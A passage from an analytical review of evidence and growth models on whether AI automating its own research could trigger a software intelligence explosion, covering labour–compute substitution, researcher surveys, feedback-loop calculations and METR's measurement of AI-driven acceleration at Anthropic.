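| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Standard errors are in brackets. Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below the threshold and 2.58 is above it. Even in the first version of the model, the data don't firmly establish that labour can replace compute.

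The second version has a more serious problem, which is that training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects that, for a given amount of training compute, companies didn't employ fewer people when staff were relatively expensive. They could have had many other reasons to keep hiring, such as a surge in investment.

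The true ratio has also changed. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI reports that the company's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has varied much.

They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the result. But that test is unreliable too, because the assumed ratio makes training compute three times the research compute that the equation is trying to explain. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, they suggest randomized experiments, perhaps with AI systems as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress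 they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### The compute behind past discoveries

Another way to judge the need for experiments is to measure how much compute past discoveries took. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments of each innovation's original paper.

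Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The Transformer paper's experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten million times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett estimates that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips.

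The compute used to develop each algorithmic innovation has been growing 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval, 1.9 to 3.4), excluding those that needed almost none. Computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain most of the rise. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a training run the size of Grok 4's will use enough compute for only about 500 of them. The rise could mean that discoveries needing little compute are running out, or that researchers use whatever compute they have. Barnett found that teams with more hardware used more compute, which is consistent with the second explanation.

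Barnett's compute totals also omit failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and innovations that companies kept secret, because he counted only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced each idea. Leaving out later tests matters for the Transformer. Experiments that used little compute showed that it worked, but researchers needed much larger ones to show how well it scaled. His totals are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because they would have used it more carefully if they had had less.

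The full cost of research can be much larger than the cost of the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took up 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Epoch AI also includes OpenAI's rehearsals for major training runs in this research spending.

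These shares show that companies value experiments highly, but they don't reveal the elasticity, because a company can spend most of its money on an input that it could replace if it had to. They do limit how much a company could gain by moving chips from one use to another. If OpenAI had given up final training runs in 2024, its budget for everything else would have grown by only about a tenth, but halving its spending on everything else would have paid for final training runs almost six times as large.

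### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies of each employee, thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced the human staff, multiplying labour by 900. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. Most of the researchers named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

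| Researcher | Speed-up in overall AI progress | Speed-up in experiments from running them at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15–20% |

If labour and compute have equal weights, a 2-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5, and a 20-fold speed-up to 0.93. But if compute has two thirds of the weight, an elasticity of 1 would give a speed-up of about 10, well within the researchers' range. Their answers also reflect the difficulty of dividing work among so many copies. The answers therefore don't show that labour and compute are complements, but they do suggest that 900 times the labour would bring a speed-up much smaller than 900-fold.

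The researchers disagreed most about small experiments. These are often limited mainly by coding time, so automated researchers could run many more of them. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. All five estimates date from March 2024, before reasoning models. The interviewers found the participants through their own professional networks.

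For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions) estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast as in 2018–2024 during some two-year period before 2029. The medians were 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. They rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent on the condition that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Both groups thought a large acceleration in the growth of physical compute unlikely, but METR didn't ask them whether a shortage of compute would hold software back.

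*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, makes the more practical objection that leading companies are so short of compute that they are unlikely to let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. Most of their compute already goes to fairly predictable improvements to the next model. This is a good reason to expect a gradual start, but companies could choose to allocate their compute differently. If automated researchers found more improvements per chip than human teams did, a company would have a strong reason to give them more chips.

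### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson accepts that compute could be a bottleneck but thinks estimates from other industries overstate the problem. Economists usually measure the elasticity in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, far less than it would in an intelligence explosion. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1. The economist Charles Jones suggests that this is because firms eventually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

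These are reasons to distrust a figure such as 0.7, but they don't support any particular alternative. An elasticity of 1 is just as untested when labour grows 100,000-fold. To redesign their methods within days, AI researchers would also need to know which new methods worked, and finding out may itself take experiments.

Davidson's next argument is specific to AI. Compute matters because it allows experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows during a software explosion even though the number of chips doesn't.

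This works only if researchers can keep experimenting on models at a given level of ability while the best models improve. If they need experiments that use, say, 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number they can run. Whitfill and Wu's second model makes this assumption. It also allows researchers to learn from smaller experiments. If they can predict results from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. A fixed reduction like this doesn't change the long-run result. To escape the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep shrinking their experiments relative to the largest training run and still learn from them.

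Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did. This is probably his best evidence against an elasticity near zero. It would be stronger if studies of software progress had excluded scale-dependent improvements, because growing gains from old discoveries could have hidden a slowdown in new ones.

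Researchers who choose experiments better could also need fewer of them. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of eight AI researchers. The median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Estimates based only on the number of workers leave out this effect.

*TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill, often called research taste, in AI systems and human experts. It expresses the skill as a compute multiplier, the factor by which better choices increase the effective amount of experiment compute. Among models from GPT-5.2 onwards, the multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on that index has been rising by about 14 points a year, which would mean roughly three doublings annually. If this carried over to research inside companies,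 it would relieve much of the shortage of experiments. But the trend covers only a short period, and some of the researchers Forethought interviewed thought that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone can. Experimental results are also noisy, which limits how much even a perfect planner could gain.

Some improvements need few experiments. Davidson mentions better scaffolding around existing models, and Chan and colleagues add that companies could shift towards approaches that rely less on compute. If several routes lead to better AI, a shortage of compute has to block all of them to stop progress, and automated researchers would concentrate on whichever was least affected. It is unclear how far such routes could take a company before it needed better trained models.

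Davidson also finds the ceilings implied by the economic estimates too low to believe. He thinks unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress at least 10-fold and probably more than 30-fold. He therefore places ρ between −0.2 and 0 (an elasticity between 0.83 and 1), a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers. He adds that the exact value within this range makes little difference early in an explosion. If labour and compute have equal weights, though, 1,000 times the labour speeds up research 10-fold when ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold when ρ is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, the speedups are 20-fold and 316-fold.

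### Limits on working in parallel

Trammell argues that each level of technology limits how much research people or AI systems can usefully do at the same time, even with plenty of compute. The Jones model leaves out this limit.

A training run is partly a sequence of calculations in which each step depends on the last. More chips allow more runs at once, but they don't shorten the time this sequence takes, as faster chips would. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

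Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", which includes accurate simulators and software for coordinating teams of AI agents. What happens after automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models still apply. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with AI software, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

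This weakens the inference from r. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, Trammell's model also predicts no explosion. If software has improved faster, the outcome still depends on parallelization technology, which nobody has measured. He expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time gain, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But the copies also have similar biases, so they may all miss the same idea.

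Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Because every group would start from the same software and have the same amount of time, the results would separate the limits on parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas much better than historical data do.

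*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models another kind of delay, a fixed time between finding an idea and using it in the AI workforce. As Ord argued, such a delay prevents a singularity, but software efficiency can still grow very fast. If r is above 1, the logarithm of efficiency is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. With an r of 1.5 and a delay of three months, the logarithm would grow about fivefold in a year. Efficiency would then rise from 10 times its starting level to roughly 100,000 times that starting level in a year. A fixed delay is therefore a much weaker constraint than a ceiling on the amount of parallel work.

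### Gains that need larger training runs

A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging its training runs, even if experiments needed little compute and automated researchers coordinated perfectly. In his 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho argues that this could be a serious bottleneck. If much of the past gain in efficiency came from using a few scale-dependent innovations in ever larger runs, automated researchers with fixed training compute would achieve less than expected from estimates of r.

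New discoveries could still bring large gains to a company that already trains very large models. Using the MIT group's results, Ho calculates that efficiency at a fixed scale of 10²³ FLOP improved an average of 2.23-fold a year. Freezing compute at a high level would therefore not have stopped progress in the past. However, most of that average comes from two changes, so it is weak evidence of how often automated researchers could find another.

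Scale-dependent ideas are also harder to discover with small experiments. Alex Paino, an OpenAI researcher whom Ho cites, says that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The opposite error, rejecting an idea that would have worked in a larger model, may be just as harmful. Researchers can reduce both risks by training each design at several sizes and comparing how quickly it improves. The MIT group's small runs already revealed the Transformer's growing advantage, and most of the gains from the GPT-2 speedrun survived in a larger model. Small experiments are therefore useful, but neither result shows that they can reliably predict results at the frontier.

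Ho gives several reasons why limited training compute might not hold back software progress. Researchers might discover innovations that bring large gains at the current scale, or many smaller ones that work equally well at any scale. Gains from better data might also depend less on scale. He notes that models improved considerably in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms. If so, automated researchers might make rapid progress by building better environments for reinforcement learning. He cautions that improvements in data could depend on scale too.

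Ho guesses that large gains without more compute are hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already. He acknowledges that this is weaker evidence about what a far larger and more capable workforce could find. His higher estimate of the speed of software progress also raises estimates of r, which makes a software intelligence explosion more likely. Overall, he thinks such an explosion is less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, but he doesn't rule it out.

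Ho and Davidson give similar estimates. Ho gives about a 15 per cent chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year if AI research is automated. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow by at least that much in under a year without more hardware.

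## Growth models fitted to the evidence

Ho and Davidson reached these odds partly by judgement. A growth model makes more of the reasoning explicit. Researchers enter measured rates of software progress, hiring and compute growth, then calculate whether the feedback loop would sustain itself. The models built so far give different answers, usually because of one or two inputs.

### From takeoff times to software alone

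Tom Davidson's "compute-centric" model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, was an early formal model of an AI takeoff. Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives his median as 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.8 to 12.5. He expected AI to help design chips as well as algorithms, so his estimate reflects progress in both hardware and software.

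Two years later, Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled the software feedback loop on its own in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from AI systems that can do all AI research. Their results depend on three parameters: the initial speed-up when those systems take over the research, the returns to research (r), and the distance between current software and the best software possible.

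Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, implies very different outcomes. Suppose that automation makes software efficiency double in the first month, and that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. With r at 0.4, the second doubling takes nearly three months and the third takes eight, so software improves about eightfold in a year. With r at 1.2, their central estimate, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take a little over six months, and with r at 3.6 they take two and a half. If r stays above 1, this simple calculation puts no limit on the number of doublings, so the size of the explosion depends entirely on the third parameter, which has the least evidence.

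*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes a fast version of this loop. In such scenarios, as Transformer describes them, AI first automates coding and AI research. Within months it produces the data and training environments for its successors and finds a learning algorithm as efficient as human learning. It can transform the world less than a year after automating its own improvement. Tadepalli notes that superhuman research taste features prominently in the group's forecast, so the scenario relies on AI choosing better experiments as well as on running more copies.

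The AI Futures Project brought its timelines forward in November 2026, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but, unlike the group, put the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. These revisions mostly concern when automation will arrive. A forecaster can be right about that date and still be wrong about r, which determines whether progress accelerates afterwards.

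### The loop as a product of three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much of a small improvement in software comes back after one trip around the loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the software again. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates without outside help if

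(returns to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software) > 1

Research effort here combines human staff, AI researchers and experiment compute. The first factor, r, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, as the 2024 study of language models found, and that staff and chips also triple, which gives an r of 1.

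They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold improvement in software has the same effect. The loop sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. The choice of index doesn't affect the conclusion, because its units cancel when the last two factors are multiplied. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

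Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated an average. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. On these figures, the loop has about 56 per cent of the strength it needs.

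Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The survey also appeared with Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one that marks the end of the 16 points. Other plausible inputs change the answer a great deal, and only the first row of this table uses Cunningham and colleagues' own inputs.

| Inputs | Strength of the loop (it needs 1) |
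|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 |
| Software improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 1.18 |
| The same, with the effect of software on capability adjusted to match | 0.65 |
| The whole productivity gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The same, with a twofold gain | 0.09 |

The second row uses Ho's best guess for the speed of software progress, which doubles r and takes the loop past the threshold. But if software has improved faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, effective compute has also grown faster, so each unit of it must have added less capability. If compute grows 5-fold and software 10-fold each year, the index's rise of about 14 points a year means that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 3.6 points instead of 6.5. This removes most of the apparent increase in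 r. The same adjustment with software tripling each year gives an r of 0.45, so the published estimate may also be somewhat too high.

The fourth row matters because 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain came late in that period, the loop could already have passed the threshold even though the average was well below it.

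The last two rows make the largest difference. The surveyed staff were describing their own work, but research also needs experiments. If labour's weight in research effort is a third, which is its estimated share of OpenAI's research spending, making labour four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this, and present 9 per cent as a figure that is below the threshold even on generous assumptions. The calculation supports that conclusion, apart from the possibility of a late gain, but it is less useful for estimating how far below the threshold the loop is.

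The calculation also ignores scale dependence, which would weaken the loop once compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this might be less serious than the historical record implies. Developers may have found methods that suit very large runs because their runs kept getting larger, which gave them little reason to look for other methods. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit the runs their chips can handle, as academic groups already do. That seems plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

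Even a loop above the threshold might accelerate only some abilities. AI could become far better at optimizing training code, where a computer can check the result, while a lack of data kept progress slow elsewhere. Software efficiency would then accelerate, but the broader capabilities that matter to the economy would accelerate only if software kept improving them at nearly the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

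### Revenue, chips and other companies

The calculation so far holds compute fixed. In practice, a company with better models earns more and can spend the money on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add two routes by which this strengthens the loop. More training compute and data raise capability directly, even if algorithms don't improve. More compute for experiments and AI researchers leads to better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of the software loop and these two routes add up to more than 1.

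They don't estimate the total, because it requires five more elasticities that nobody has measured well. A rough calculation suggests that revenue could matter a great deal. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, revenue has to add 0.44 for the combined loop to reach the threshold of 1. If a company's purchases of training compute rise in proportion to its revenue, and training compute has the effect on capability that they assume, each point on the index would have to raise revenue by about 7 per cent. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the index has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by roughly 8 per cent per point. If better models had caused all of that growth, the combined loop would be slightly above the threshold.

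This revenue figure is close to a best case, because revenue also rises when customers adopt models that already exist, and AI companies pay for much of their research with investors' money. The effect is harder to see across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If the software loop has a strength of only 0.19, the total is about 0.7 even with the generous figure for revenue.

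Feedback through revenue is also slower than feedback through software. The condition determines whether progress accelerates but not how long each round takes, and a round that includes building data centres can take years. An acceleration that depended on revenue would therefore give more warning than a software intelligence explosion, and governments would have more opportunities to intervene. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

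Improvements can also spread between companies, which a calculation for a single company leaves out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder and calls the result a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. Each company's own number can be below 1 while the whole industry's is above it. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined number is 1.1. Burtsev's model isn't fitted to data, so it doesn't estimate how much improvements spread between real companies, but it does suggest that the 0.56 for one company understates the feedback across the industry.

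### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI are both necessary

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as it is now, while Tadepalli asks where it would lead if recent software trends continued with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. He divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks, so an efficiency gain is equivalent to hiring more AI researchers. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones.

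The tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one limits the value of the rest. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above

(human-only output) × (share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half of all tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times what the human staff would produce alone. If it can do 90 per cent, the ceiling is about 370 times, because the whole staff can concentrate on the remaining tenth of tasks. Making AI cheaper brings research output closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise it, so efficiency alone eventually stops helping.

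Capability alone fails because it doesn't increase the amount of AI labour the chips can supply. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and its chips can run AI systems that do the work of another 1,000. Teaching the AI to do more kinds of task lets the company use that labour where it is most useful, but total output can't exceed the work of 2,000 researchers. After that, only efficiency gains can increase the workforce. In the long run, growth is limited by whichever improves more slowly, capability or efficiency.

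Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and both values have to exceed 1. The r for efficiency is the 1.07 that Tadepalli gets from growth in efficiency and in research staff.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He fits a Pareto distribution to how research time is divided between short and long tasks, so the share of time spent on tasks above a given length falls by the same fraction each time that length doubles. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before.

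The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Software progress alone then shrinks the human-only share of research by about 1.16 log points a year. Dividing that rate by 0.39 (1 − σ) and by growth in research staff (0.86) gives a return of 3.45. On these estimates, capability is improving much faster than an explosion requires, while efficiency is improving only just fast enough.

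The figure of 3.45 is less secure than its distance from 1 suggests. The Pareto distribution is based on the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took skilled people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while a research project can take months. The return falls to about 1.4 if Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, or if human and AI tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0). With both changes, it falls to about 0.5.

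### The 49 per cent of simulations

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each of six inputs at random from a range based on published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of draws, only the return for capability in 37 per cent, only the return for efficiency in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. Efficiency was slower than capability in 80 per cent of draws.

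Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is mostly about past AI development. That evidence is too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model is right. We should also expect a share near one half when the central estimate of the deciding input is close to the threshold and the range around it is wide. Efficiency alone passes in 56 per cent of draws.

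The 49 per cent figure also counts returns that barely pass the threshold for an explosion together with returns far above it. In Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 means the growth rate rises by only about 5 per cent each time cumulative research doubles, which would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth. A return of 2.21, the upper end of his range for the slower kind of progress, means the growth rate more than doubles with each such doubling of research.

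Tadepalli considers the outcome's sensitivity to the rate of efficiency progress more important. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The rest comes from interactions between inputs. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

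These percentages cover only uncertainty inside the model, which includes only inference compute. A shortage of compute for experiments or for training better models therefore can't stop an explosion in any draw, however likely that may be in reality, and adds nothing to the measured uncertainty. If the model included experiments, uncertainty about how well labour can replace them might well matter as much as uncertainty about the efficiency rate.

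Counting experiment compute as an input to past research would also reduce the return to efficiency, from 1.07 to 0.80. But leaving out the one estimate that removes scale-dependent gains, and splitting its weight between the other two training-based estimates, would raise the return to about 1.24. The model excludes full automation and any explosion from AI with better judgement than the best human researchers, except where that judgement counts as efficiency on a task. The 49 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

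Tadepalli's central estimate is above the threshold and Cunningham and colleagues' is below it, but both can be right. A loop that is too weak today, because AI still adds only modestly to total research effort, could become strong enough once AI does most of the research. In Tadepalli's model, the threshold applies to that later stage.

### Naam's much weaker loop

In a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to automate its own research at some point, but he doubts that this would cause runaway acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

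Naam's estimate implies a much larger shortfall than the 9 per cent figure, which would require the loop to be only 1.8 times stronger. Correcting for labour's share of research effort would produce about this difference. If that share is a third, a fourfold gain in labour productivity leaves the loop about 5 times too weak, and a twofold gain leaves it about 11 times too weak. A twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a separate METR survey. Naam's figure is therefore a reasonable description of AI's average effect on research up to mid-2026, if experiments limit research as much as their share of spending suggests.

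In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam cites OpenAI figures that support the same conclusion. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If research effort rose 1.6-fold over 16 points, the loop would also be about 5 times too weak. But experiments per researcher are a poor measure of effort, because the number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, and the count doesn't reflect whether AI helped researchers choose better ones.

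If the effect of AI is growing quickly, averages like these are weak evidence of how strong the loop is now. The shortfall could have averaged 5 to 10 times since early 2025 and still be much smaller by late 2026. Naam also wrote before METR's November report. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), summarizes that report as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

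Naam's other evidence is about how long a task AI can do without help, and it bears more directly on Tadepalli's model. Based on benchmark trends, he would expect OpenAI's models in mid-2026 to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person between 4 and 11 hours. On the company's own research tasks, they reached that success rate only for tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. He takes this as a reason not to describe *AI 2027* as on track, since the scenario implied about 11 hours by July 2026.

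A gap like this doesn't change Tadepalli's result if it stays the same size, because his calculation depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on how long it is. With his other inputs unchanged, his return to capability would stay above 1 as long as the horizon on real research tasks doubled at least every 15 months. Naam notes that OpenAI's July figure was similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. This could mean that the horizon on real tasks is growing slowly. However, even if it had grown at the benchmark pace, July's figure would have been only about 1.6 times the average, and researchers may give harder tasks to better models.

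### Whether more copies count as more researchers

Most of these models treat additional AI researchers as if they were additional staff. In Forethought's toy calculation, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. According to Naam, Chan and colleagues assume a larger effect, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4 in the Jones model, whereas Tadepalli rules out any value above 1.

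Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents show far smaller gains. He finds that on hard problems the benefit of adding agents grows at best with the logarithm of their number, so each doubling of the team adds at most a fixed amount. A loop with returns this weak can't keep accelerating. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of agents, which raises research effort from 10 units to 11, then 12, then 13. If each doubling also takes 15 per cent more research than the last, as it did for computer chips, a steady pace requires 10, 11.5, 13.2 and then 15.2 units. Research effort falls short after the first doubling, even though 15 per cent is a slow increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas.

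Cunningham and colleagues report a similar pattern in AI research. METR gave agents increasing budgets to speed up NanoGPT training and compared the results with the cost of human labour, which was about $2,500 per 1 per cent speed-up according to interviews with contributors. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress once they had spent a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run. If they hold more generally, they are a serious problem for Tadepalli's efficiency estimate, because Tadepalli infers the value of more AI researchers from what companies achieved by hiring more people.

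Both results apply to the agents available at the time, and better agents may keep making progress for longer. They also concern many agents working on the same problem, where duplication should be worst. Naam himself says that more agents can solve many separate problems faster, and much of the work of improving a model consists of separate problems, such as cleaning different kinds of data or building new training environments. There, the number of useful copies depends mainly on how many such problems a company has and how many experiments it can run on them.

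## Measurements from inside AI companies

Growth models need an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, and until 2026 outsiders had little evidence beyond public benchmarks and staff surveys. That year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published some of their own records, and Anthropic let METR examine far more. The resulting figures range from no significant speed-up to a twelvefold one, partly because some measure lines of code, some one person's output and others a whole company's progress.

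### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount, and about 15 interviews.

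METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published measurement behind this judgement is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

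The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines internal benchmarks with public ones, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, so a point on its scale isn't the same as a point on Epoch AI's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. METR also included models that Anthropic had not released, which raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released its Haiku 5.5 model.

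The size of the jump depends on the date chosen for the end of the old trend. METR chose October 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In April, with data on fewer models, Anthropic had tried two dates of its own. With the new trend starting at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the new trend starting at Opus 4.6, released in February, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, because the new trend then consisted of little more than the leap to Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier date is safer because it doesn't rest on one exceptional model. Even so, Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR's estimate varied more with the choice of method than its confidence interval suggests.

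According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives an AI speedup of 1.2 times if the overall speedup is 1.3 times, and 2.1 times if it is 3 times.

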